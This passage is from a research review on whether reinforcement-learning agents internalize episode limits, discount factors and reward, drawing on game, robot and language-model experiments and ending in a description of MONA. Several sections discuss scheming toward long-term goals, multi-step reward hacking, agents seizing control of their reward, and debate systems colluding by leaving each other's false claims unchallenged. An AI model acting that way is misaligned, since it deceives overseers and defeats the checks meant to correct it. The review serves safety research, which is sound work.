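Both sides of this argument assume that training gives the agent a goal, and they ask how far that goal extends. Turner argues that reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that we should not expect the usual training methods to produce such an agent. If they do not, it is a mistake to ask whether the agent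 wants this episode's reward or all future reward.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of what training might strengthen instead. When an agent detects trash near the centre of its view, it runs a routine that grabs the trash. This is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. An agent made of such patterns has no time horizon in any useful sense. If the episode ends at step 1,000 and the agent keeps running, it will grab trash at step 1,001, which looks like concern for the future. But it will also walk past a machine that scatters trash every hour, as if indifferent to the future, because it has no pattern for switching the machine off.

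Hubinger and colleagues allow for agents like this, since they say a trained network need not contain a mesa-objective. The disagreement is about how often capable networks will contain one. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, one participant expected the stamp collector to repeat the kinds of behaviour that had brought it stamps before. Another replied that an agent with a model of the world can foresee changes without living through them, so selection should favour agents that plan. The first answered that this holds only if the agent's internal model is accurate, nothing in the environment can exploit the model's errors, and no simpler habits do better with the same amount of computation.

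The type of algorithm also matters. Turner's essay addresses policy-gradient methods in which the agent has no built-in model of its environment. *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner agrees that a program that explicitly searches for plans with the highest reward does optimize reward. Engineers write the time horizon into such a program's search, so the question of whether the program has internalized it doesn't arise.

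For a network trained by policy gradients, Turner's argument seems to weaken both the prediction that short episodes produce an agent that wants nothing beyond the episode and the opposing prediction that training without a time limit turns habits into long-term plans. But long, varied tasks probably favor networks that plan, so the argument may apply less well to agents trained on them.

### Safety proposals that depend on an episode limit

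Some researchers want AI systems to have short horizons, because an agent that does not care about the future has little use for lasting power. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) make the most formal proposal of this kind in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), chooses actions to maximize its total reward in the current episode and gives no weight to reward in later episodes. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room and enters the rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, so by the time BoMAI could affect anything outside, no reward it cares about remains.

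BoMAI's goal is part of its algorithm, so the proof needs no assumption about what goals training produces, only about the world model that BoMAI learns from experience. Several models may fit its observations. In a dangerous one, the reward depends on events outside the room that BoMAI can influence. Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models that use less memory, and assume that the dangerous models need more memory than an accurate harmless one. Under this and some other assumptions, they prove that BoMAI eventually has no incentive to affect the outside world.

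Suppose engineers put a neural network in the same room and train it by policy gradients on the same episodes. The network might learn to want coins at any time, not just during the current episode. It would then have a reason to influence what the operator does after leaving the room when the episode ends. The room still prevents outside events from changing the reward, but this is reassuring only if the network cares about nothing but that reward. The engineers would have to assume that training had limited the network's goal to the episode, which is the point in dispute.

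Carlsmith describes a less formal way of using short-horizon systems for long-term work. Suppose a person wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but does not know how. An AI that cares only about the immediate reward for its latest suggestion could still help if the person can recognize a good next step, because the AI's best strategy would then be to suggest steps that lead to the money. This also requires that the AI cannot seize control of its reward and that its goal really does end with each suggestion. On the last condition, Carlsmith considers it a fair concern that we may not have enough control over what AI systems learn to want.

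In another proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who wins. *Non-myopia stories* points out that debate also depends on the systems' time horizons. If each system wants only to win the current debate, it has a reason to expose the other's false claims. If they also care about future debates, they are in a repeated game and might do better by leaving each other's false claims unchallenged. MONA, a training method for language-model agents described in a later section, shortens the period over which the agent gets credit for its actions, which raises the same question about what the agent learns to want.

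These proposals work by removing an incentive. Turner's position poses a different difficulty for them, because an agent that runs on habits does not respond to incentives the way a planner does. If training on other tasks had given the network a habit of asking people for more access, it might ask the operator too, even though it would gain nothing. A short horizon would not prevent this, so the engineers would also need to test for the habit directly.

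### Which traits spread during training

So far the arguments have been about which kinds of agent training might produce. Several researchers have recently tried to describe the process quantitatively. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how the average level of any trait changes in one training update. A trait is a property that we can score in each of the model's outputs, such as flattery, or reasoning that looks beyond the episode. Let s be an output's score and let ω be its probability after the update divided by its probability before. If the scoring rule stays fixed, then

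change in average trait level = Cov(ω, s).

This is part of the Price equation, which George Price introduced in evolutionary biology in 1970. The trait becomes more common if the update tends to make outputs with it more probable, whether or not the reward is related to the trait.

If s is either 0 or 1, and a fraction p of outputs have the trait, the covariance is p(1−p) times the difference between the average ω of outputs with the trait and those without it. Here, the trait is reasoning about "coins ever". When no choice trades coins now against coins later, this reasoning earns the same reward as reasoning about "coins this episode", so the reward does not make the difference nonzero. When training offers such trades, the difference is negative and reasoning about "coins ever" becomes rarer.

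The difference could also be positive. Perhaps outputs with reasoning about the distant future also tend to contain more careful planning, and careful planning earns more reward within the episode. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Suppose 1% of outputs contain reasoning about coins at any time, including after the episode, and each update makes those outputs 2% more likely relative to the rest. After about 230 updates they would make up half of all outputs, even though training never rewarded coins that arrived after the episode. But if no output has the trait at first, p is zero and selection cannot spread it.

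Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action and never on the trait, but the trait still spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The formula closely matched the measured change in how far wrong suggestions swayed the model. These results are good evidence that they can measure selection accurately, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict it in advance, because the formula is an identity and ω has to come from comparing the model before and after each update.

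*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a separate framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to identify and measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. The researchers verified the framework across different models and training pipelines.

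*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that reason about how to get reward and those that use a skill specific to the task. Whichever approach gets more reward becomes more common. A task-specific skill improves mainly through practice on similar tasks, while reasoning about reward may improve through practice on all of them. With enough different tasks, reward-seeking can therefore become the more common approach even if it is very rare at first.

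This result requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help the attempts that reason about reward, which its author considers unrealistic. Variety among tasks should also favour anything else that transfers well, including skills unrelated to seeking reward, such as arithmetic, as one reader of the essay remarked.

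This hypothesis suggests that varied training will weaken narrow habits, which makes Turner's picture less likely for models trained on many kinds of task. But a general strategy can have a short or a long time horizon. Redwood Research notes that wanting to do well in training and scheming for a long-term goal are both simple, because in each case a single goal applies everywhere, so variety could favour either. The two may also be hard to tell apart by behaviour. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that current models are pursuing coherent long-term schemes, but warns that a model with a long-term objective could behave exactly like one that is only gaming a test.

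If short-term and long-term reasoning earn the same reward, which one prevails may depend on the model's state before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a pattern that starts out more common gets more reinforcement and so becomes even more common. Before reinforcement learning, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text by people who care about what happens next year. It could therefore start with a good deal of long-term reasoning, even if its episodes are short.

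## Experiments with game and robot agents

Researchers can measure a shortcut's effect by training two agents that differ only in that shortcut and comparing how they behave. Work on video games and simulated robots, most of it from before 2022, includes many such comparisons. They are good evidence about how a shortcut affects training, but weaker evidence about whether an agent has internalized it, because researchers usually test an agent in the environment where they trained it.

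### Clipped rewards in Atari games

The convention of clipping Atari rewards to between −1 and 1 goes back at least to 2015, when DeepMind's DQN learned to play a variety of the games. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already in that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but DQN received a reward of 1 for either. If every reward in a game is at least 1, a clipped agent learns to maximize the number of times it scores instead of its total points.

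Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, tried to remove reward clipping. Using the raw rewards doesn't work well, because larger rewards cause larger changes to the network. The typical size of these changes varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 57 games, so no single learning rate suited all of them. They developed Pop-Art, which leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the targets that the network learns to predict.

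Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these bootstrapped targets, and trains the network to output (Y − μ)/σ for a target Y. Multiplying the output by σ and adding μ gives the value in points. But every change to μ and σ would then alter the values of all states, including those that have nothing to do with the latest reward. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights w and bias b of the network's last layer at the same time:

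w_new = (σ/σ_new)w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1, and the network outputs 3 for some state, so the state's value is 3 points. Large rewards then move μ to 100 and σ to 50. The adjusted network outputs (3 − 100)/50 = −1.94, and the value is still 50 × (−1.94) + 100 = 3 points. The updates stay at a manageable size, and the agent can still learn that a ghost is worth more than a pellet.

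Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, with clipping and with Pop-Art. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent cared no more about ghosts than about pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. The table gives scores for some of the games that changed most:

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
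| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero. In Star Gunner it did worse than random play. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot a mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The agent trained with clipping ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which is safer and earns more over a long game. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame discounting, since with γ = 0.99 both agents consider only the next dozen or so seconds, and this did more harm once clipping was removed.

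The clipped Ms. Pac-Man agent probably did not lack the ability to hunt ghosts, since the same kind of network learned to do so with Pop-Art. It is harder to tell whether its behavior reflected a preference or a belief, because the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, and this estimate is both its prediction of reward and its only ranking of the options. The prediction was correct, since a ghost brought a reward of 1 in training. To separate preference from belief, a tester would have to tell the agent that ghosts are now worth more, but DQN can learn this only through more training.

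### Alternatives to clipping

By 2021, another method had overtaken Pop-Art as the main way to learn from unclipped Atari rewards, according to Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*. This method, target compression, applies the function

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx

to the value estimates, where ε is a small positive number. If we ignore ε, 25 points become 4.1 and 1,600 points become 39.0. The ghost is still worth more than the pellet, but the difference no longer causes such large updates.

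Target compression could also bias an agent against risk. The network learns the average of the compressed values, so an even chance of 1,600 points or nothing has a compressed value of 19.5, which corresponds to only about 420 points. The agent would therefore choose a guaranteed 500 points, although the gamble is worth 800 on average. This apparent dislike of risk would come only from a function that the agent's designers chose to make learning stable.

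Both methods can fail when the size of the rewards changes within a game. Dann and Thangarajah built a game called Ponglantis, which begins as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the agent has scored 10 points. The Pop-Art agent made little progress beyond the Pong phase, probably because the first large rewards increased σ so much that the learning signal from Pong almost disappeared. This is a limit on the agent's ability, since reaching Atlantis would have greatly increased its reward under its objective. Target compression did somewhat better but also struggled.

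In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) made both clipping and discounting optional. They point out that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. In Bowling, for example, a strike counts no more than a single pin when rewards are clipped. One version of their agent estimates ten values for each action, one for each combination of discount factor (0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 or 1) and clipped or unclipped reward. Before each episode, a separate rule selects the estimate that seems most likely to lead to a high true score, and the agent follows it throughout.

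Once the researchers had balanced the sizes of the ten learning signals, this agent did much better than agents with a single estimate. Schaul and colleagues think that being able to pursue clipped rewards explains a good part of the improvement. The network doesn't seem to have internalized any single discount factor, because it can be patient in one episode and myopic in the next without any change to its parameters. However, Castro noted in 2025 that many researchers still simply clip rewards.

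### A hopping robot with different discount factors

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, varied the discount factor for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the score is the undiscounted total reward. They trained five agents at each of eight values of γ, both with the ordinary reward and with a learned substitute. Their average scores were:

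| Training γ | Ordinary reward | Learned substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

With the ordinary reward, the score is highest at γ = 0.99 and falls on both sides. Tessler and Mannor attribute the low scores below 0.99 to the agents' short planning horizon and the low score at γ = 1 to unstable learning. The wrong objective cannot explain the low score at γ = 1, because the training and evaluation objectives are the same there.

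The substitute reward is meant to make an agent that discounts behave as if it didn't. In principle, a designer could divide the reward at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.8, 2 units at step 5 would become 6.1 units, which the agent would discount back to 2. But the rewards soon become enormous. With γ = 0.9, the reward at step 100 would be about 38,000 times its original size. Tessler and Mannor instead train a second network on pairs of recorded attempts or parts of attempts. It learns a reward function that gives the higher discounted total to whichever of the two has the higher true total. The robot's agent then learns from this reward function alone.

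At γ = 0.97, the substitute reward more than tripled the average score, and the best of the five agents reached 3,071. The robot could therefore hop well with this policy network and discount factor, so the main problem seems to have been the ordinary reward, discounted at 0.97. But the substitute may also have made learning easier by giving the agent more guidance at each step, as substitute rewards did in a small grid that Tessler and Mannor studied.

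That grid is a clearer example of a bad discounted objective. The agent loses 1 unit per step until it reaches a wall, but only 0.5 per step in a puddle on the way. When the discount factor γ is below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and finishes with a total of −11, while the best possible total is −6.5.

It is still too early to say that the γ = 0.97 agents prefer early reward, because each learned a way of moving in one environment and the researchers did not offer the trained agents a choice between an early and a late reward. The agents with the substitute reward also illustrate Pitis's result. They hop as though later steps matter, because their reward function makes up for a γ of 0.97.

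### Replacing fixed settings with learned ones

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much Atari agents depend on fixed shortcuts. Their agent used Pop-Art instead of reward clipping and learned its own discount factor, γ. The algorithm updates the agent using the current γ, measures how the update affects undiscounted return on the next batch of experience, and moves γ in the direction that would have increased that return.

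The researchers then replaced one component at a time. An agent that trained directly on undiscounted return did very poorly overall, although in Bowling it beat the best agents of the time. The learned discount factor did slightly better than a fixed, tuned one. Its value varied greatly between games. The effective horizon rose to almost 1,000 steps or more in Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, but shrank during training in Surround and Double Dunk.

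Clipping was harder to replace. Training on raw rewards again did very poorly, and Pop-Art did much better, but clipping still performed significantly better than both. Hessel and colleagues suggest that counting rewards, weighted by size only up to the clipping limit, is a very good strategy in many Atari games. They also dropped the convention of ending a training episode whenever the player loses a life, but they did so in every experiment, so its effect can't be determined from their results.

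Finally, they trained the adaptive agent and an agent with all the usual Atari shortcuts on 28 simulated control tasks, without any new tuning. The adaptive agent did much better. All the rewards were already between 0 and 1, so clipping could not have distorted the objective. The two agents also differed in several other ways. The result is evidence that the Atari settings, taken together, suit other tasks badly. Both agents learned the new tasks from scratch, so the result doesn't show that an agent carried values from one task to another.

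### Time limits

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when an algorithm treats a training time limit as a real ending and when it doesn't. In one of their examples, an agent starts somewhere in a small grid and has three steps to reach a goal. One goal is worth 50 and another 20, and each move costs 1. They trained three agents on these three-step episodes:

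- An agent with no clock, whose algorithm treated the time limit as a real ending, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.
- An agent that could see how many steps remained went to the nearest goal if there was enough time and otherwise stayed where it was.
- An agent with no clock, whose algorithm estimated the value of what would have followed the limit, always headed for the goal worth 50.

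In experiments with the simulated Hopper robot, an agent with a clock and 300-step episodes hopped efficiently, then threw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues trained another agent on episodes of only 200 steps, using an algorithm that did not treat the time limit as an ending. That agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

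The second agent supports the earlier point that short episodes need not make an agent short-sighted. It also makes inability a less likely explanation for the dive, since the same robot can clearly keep going. But the dive could still come from a belief or a preference. If the agent kept hopping when a tester fixed its clock at 300 steps, the dive would depend on how much time the agent thinks is left. The experiment would not show whether the agent believes that nothing happens after the limit, as was true in its training, or doesn't care what happens then.

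A time limit can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to time. In another of these tasks, a driver stuck behind a line of cars can wait, with a 50% chance of moving forward, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving forward and a 10% chance of a crash. The driver is rewarded only for reaching an exit before time runs out. The agent with a clock learned to vary how often it overtakes depending on the time and distance left. It takes risks only to reach the exit, though someone who saw just a few of its risky moves might think it likes risk.

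Newer software such as Gymnasium distinguishes real endings from time-outs. Tessler and Mannor note that the original code for their algorithm already treated time-outs as non-terminal. They changed this for the Hopper sweep because they wanted a task that ended after 1,000 steps, and they gave the agent a clock.

### Rewards from human trainers

Discounting and episode endings can interact badly when a person supplies the reward. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked people to teach an agent to cross a 30-cell grid by pressing one key for a reward of 1 and another for −1. The agent learned to predict its trainer's rewards and planned with a discount factor chosen by the researchers. It recalculated its plan about 40 times per step, so its policy was always close to the best one for the rewards it predicted.

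When reaching the goal ended the episode, agents with a low γ did best, and performance fell steeply as γ approached 1. Knox and Stone trace this to people's tendency to give more positive than negative reward. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. An agent next to the goal earns 1 by taking the last step, which ends the episode. If it instead steps back and forth forever, its total discounted reward is γ/(1−γ²), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.62 and is about 50 when γ = 0.99. An agent with a high γ therefore never finishes the task. Knox and Stone call such a loop a "positive circuit", and 86.6% of the trainers created one.

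In another version, reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start, and the rewards from its next attempt still counted. The agent no longer lost future reward by finishing, and it performed well for any γ below 1.

This experiment leaves little doubt about the cause, because the researchers set the discount factor γ in the planning algorithm themselves. The agent that circles near the goal predicts that reaching it will end the episode, and it avoids the goal because it values later reward almost as much as immediate reward. Its behavior may look like a failure to plan far enough ahead. The myopic agent goes to the goal, as the trainer wants, only because it ignores the later reward it will lose.

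The small chain of states in which Hessel and colleagues tested discount factors has a similar loop. Near the right-hand end, a step left gives a reward of −1 and a step right gives more than 1. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, an agent would do better by moving back and forth forever than by collecting the final reward of 9. This may partly explain why discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9 worked best there.

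A limit on an agent's ability can produce similar failures. Knox and Stone also tried agents that mostly updated their value estimates for nearby states, as many learning algorithms do. Generous trainers caused problems for these agents even when reaching the goal did not end the episode. Today, developers who train language models on human judgements usually score a whole reply at once, so the model has no stream of small rewards to prolong.

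### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues tested a trained agent in a setting where its reward no longer coincided with something that usually accompanied it. They trained the agent on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then put the coin somewhere else without training the agent any further. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did this less often if they had also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

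The agent clearly kept its general ability to play, but it might not have been able to pick out the coin, since it never needed to in training. It might also have expected a reward at the end of the level, or have come to value getting there. We could usually test for such a belief by letting the agent find out that it is wrong. But an agent that neither learns nor remembers anything between levels will run to the end every time, however often it finds nothing there. For such an agent, a fixed false belief and a preference differ mostly in how we describe them.

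In another of their experiments, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. This looks more like a means that has become an end, although a habit of picking up keys would produce the same behavior.

These results make it more plausible that agents internalize features of their training that the designers did not care about. They are only indirect evidence about discounting, because an agent can see a key or the end of a level but not its discount factor.

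### Choices beyond the training horizon

A more direct test would be to train agents that differ only in γ, move them to an unfamiliar setting without further training, and let them choose between earlier and later rewards. A literature search found no study that has done this with game or robot agents.

The nearest candidate is a foraging task in which an agent must decide when to leave a patch of food that is running out and travel to a new one. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) calculates how long an agent should stay, given its discount rate and usual travel time. It compares leaving at once with staying for one more step, each followed by 5,000 simulated steps of foraging and travelling. If an agent's choices match the result, it has learned to maximize its discounted return, but the match doesn't show how it would trade off early and late rewards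 in a different kind of task.

Knox and Stone changed their agents' environments to test what the agents had learned. They found evidence that a high γ helps, because the trainer's rewards can then convey where the goal is and not just which steps to take. But the agents make new plans using the γ their designers wrote into them, so they don't need to internalize one.

The missing experiment could offer agents trained with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 a choice between 1 unit of reward now and 2 units after 20 steps. The later reward is worth about 0.24 when discounted by 0.9 and about 1.64 when discounted by 0.99. If the agents chose differently in a maze that was new to both, and the tester had ruled out differences in their beliefs and foresight as the cause, this would be good evidence that they had internalized their discount factors. However, an agent trained on a single game usually plays an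 unfamiliar one badly, so a strange choice might only mean that it is confused. The researchers could train it on the new game first, but that training would also require a discount factor, and the agent might have learned its choices there.

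## Experiments that vary the training horizon of language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task by acting, for example by clicking a link or typing a command, and then reading the result. Unlike most game-playing agents, it can make a reasonable attempt at tasks it has never practised, and it can read a message with the number of steps it has left. Researchers can therefore train it on runs of one length and test it on runs of another.

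### Why training runs are short

Long runs take a lot of computation and time. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a model's answer to a math problem takes from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, while an agent's run often takes 10 to 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. The agent must generate its part of this text and wait for websites or programs to respond before it gets any reward.

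A single reward at the end is also hard to learn from, because many methods reinforce every token in a run by the same amount. Suppose an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, acts correctly for the next 40 turns, and fails the task. Training then discourages the 40 good actions as much as the bad one. Longer runs contain more actions that don't affect the result, so it takes more runs to identify the actions that do.

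Memory is another limit, because a model can take in only so much text at once and a few web pages can fill that space. The web agents in *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) could see only their three most recent observations and a list of all their past actions.

### Web agents with a step limit

Shen and colleagues trained agents based on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on WebArena, a set of test websites that includes a shop and a forum. An agent could click, type, scroll, go back, search, or stop and give an answer. The researchers allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 steps per attempt at a task during training, kept only the successful attempts, and trained the agent to imitate them. In the tests, every agent had up to 30 steps, though most tasks need about six.

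The 5-step agent learned quickly, then got worse with more training. In the tests it often stopped early, even though it was allowed six times as many steps as in training. The 20-step agent learned slowly. At first it treated going back and trying random links as signs of success, probably because some successful runs happened to contain them. It took several rounds of training to recover. It did better than the others on a site that required exploration and about the same on the forum.

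The choice of training runs could explain why the agent stopped early, even if it had no relevant belief or preference. Every run that the 5-step agent imitated had ended within five steps, so training made it more likely to stop by then. It also never learned from a success that took six steps, so it may have lacked the skill for longer tasks. Shen and colleagues add that a short limit leaves fewer successful runs to learn from. Impatience within the run is a less likely explanation, because success at step 5 received the same reward as success at step 2. However, success at step 6 received no reward, so the results would also fit an agent that was indifferent to anything after the limit.

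The model stopped too soon even before this training. When the untrained agent announced that it had finished, the researchers asked it to pause and think again. After one request, it changed its action about 25% of the time, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. Some of the 5-step agent's early stopping may therefore come from the original model. The result also shows that an agent can stop early even when it is able to continue and has no firm preference for stopping. But the request hints that the answer is wrong, so it may also have changed the agent's beliefs.

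To get the benefits of both short and long runs, Shen and colleagues raised the step limit during training. They compared two schedules, where i is the number of the training round:

- additive: limit = min(10 + i, 30)
- multiplicative: limit = min(10 × i, 30)

The additive schedule reaches 20 steps after ten rounds, while the multiplicative one reaches 30 in the third round. Their success rates were 29.50% and 32.25%, respectively. With only 62 test tasks, the difference is less than two tasks, so it is weak evidence for the faster schedule.

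A larger experiment gives better evidence that raising the limit helps. The researchers generated 128,000 training tasks for WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites, and 11,000 for WebArena. They used the multiplicative schedule and compared it with fixed limits:

| Training | Success on WebVoyager | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
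| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps was worse than no training, because the agent soon began to wander. The agent with a fixed limit of 10 took fewer and fewer steps during training. The agent with a rising limit took fewer steps at first and then more. Early in training, when it had to find a recipe, it kept returning to the first one it had found, but later it went back to the list and tried others. On GitHub, however, it succeeded less often than the agent with a fixed limit of 10 (45.2% versus 70.9%), partly because it sometimes left the site to use a search engine.

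Whatever made the agent's early runs short did not last once the limit rose, which suggests that further training can undo the effect of a short limit fairly easily. The result doesn't show whether that effect was a habit or a preference, or whether it would fade in an agent that had stopped training.

### Terminal agents that imitate longer or shorter examples

Developers can also shorten the examples that an agent imitates. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. They trained four versions of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 59,000 recorded runs by a stronger model. Each version learned from only the first 4,096 (4K), 8,192 (8K), 12,288 (12K) or 16,384 (16K) tokens of each run. Each version made eight attempts at every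 task in Terminal-Bench, a standard set of terminal tasks.

| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |
| Successful attempts, all tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes out of 8, repairing a Fortran build | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Successes out of 8, vim-terminal-task | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average turns per run, vim-terminal-task | 28.3 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 23.1 |

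Dang and colleagues conclude that the 4K agent gives up too easily and the 16K agent persists too long. The Fortran task is good evidence for the benefit of longer examples, because the build has to fail before the agent can repair it. In another task, collecting data from a website, the 4K agent never recovered after seeing the relevant bug, and in some runs it dismissed the bug as acceptable. The 16K agent recovered in four of its five successes on that task, but in some of its failures it broke a working script it had written while trying to fix a small formatting problem.

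From 12K to 16K, 11 tasks gained a total of 18 successes and 13 tasks lost a total of 19, so the overall totals are almost equal. Successful runs also became longer, from an average of 10.8 turns to 12.7.

Dang and colleagues give vim-terminal-task as an example of too much persistence, since the 16K agent ran longer than the 8K agent but solved the task in only 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8. This is weak evidence, because two agents that each had a 50% chance of success per attempt would differ by two or more successes about 45% of the time. The 4K agent also had the longest runs on this task, which doesn't fit the idea that it gives up easily. The evidence from all tasks together is more convincing.

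The recorded runs included no rewards, so the training had no later reward to discount or ignore. The 4K agent had seen few examples of recovering from a late error, so it probably lacked the skill. Every ending it had seen came within the first 4,096 tokens, which could also have taught it to stop early. The 16K agent had seen many more examples of a model continuing to fix things, and may have learned to continue whether or not anything needed fixing. Such a habit would explain its persistence at least as well as concern for the final result would.

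Dang and colleagues explain why longer examples eventually stop helping with a bound on the agent's error in imitating full runs. If training covers the first H decisions of N recorded runs, the error beyond the lowest possible is, with high probability, at most

B(H) + c√((C(H) + d)/N),

where c and d do not depend on H. B(H) is the error that can remain because training leaves out later decisions, and the researchers assume that it does not grow with H. C(H) measures how complicated the behaviour to be learned is, and it does not shrink as H grows. A longer horizon can therefore reduce the first term while increasing the second, which more data would bring down. The bound concerns imitation and not success at tasks, and Dang and colleagues say that it doesn't explain why the 16K agent persists too long.

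They also tried training in two stages, first on 8K examples and then on the 16K examples whose later parts the 8K agent predicted best. The best version succeeded 126 times, compared with 110 for ordinary 16K training. But using all the eligible long examples in the second stage gave 123 successes, so most of the gain seems to come from starting with short examples, as with the web agents' rising limit. The two-stage agents also trained for more passes through the data, which may have helped.

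### How a longer horizon can weaken a goal

An agent trained on long runs may do badly because the test is hard. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) varied the training horizon while keeping the difficulty of the test fixed. They studied simulated robots, not language models. Each policy learned from recordings and received the current state and a goal as input. For every recorded action, the researchers used a state that the robot reached later in the same recording as the goal, and they varied how much later that state was.

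In the tests, a planner with perfect knowledge of the task gave each policy a series of nearby goals, always at the same distance. Policies that imitated the recordings were much worse at reaching these goals if they had trained on distant ones. The drop was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how much information a goal gives about the next action. Suppose a robot must put three cubes in place, and the recordings use all six orders equally often. The final arrangement does not determine which cube to move first, but the arrangement after one move does. Zhou and colleagues prove that, given the current state, a later state never carries more information about the current action than an earlier one. A network trained on distant goals therefore learns to rely on the current state and neglect the goal, even when the goal is near. Mixing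 unrelated states into the training goals also made policies worse, which supports this explanation.

The researchers then trained long-horizon policies to respond to changes in the current state the way a short-horizon policy does. This raised success on a set of three-cube tasks from 4% to 30%, so the neglect of goals was at least partly reversible.

Such a policy is better described as never having learned to use its goal than as not caring about it, because the goal seldom helped it choose an action in training. The web agent that wandered when it had a fixed limit of 30 steps might have had a similar problem, since a distant result gives little information about which link to click next, but this is speculative.

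### MONA: a short horizon on purpose

So far, short runs have mainly been a way to save computation and reduce noise. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a short horizon as a safety measure. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want, and to work even if nobody can recognise the hack.

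Training with MONA handles each action as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the task gives an immediate reward, r_I, which may be zero.
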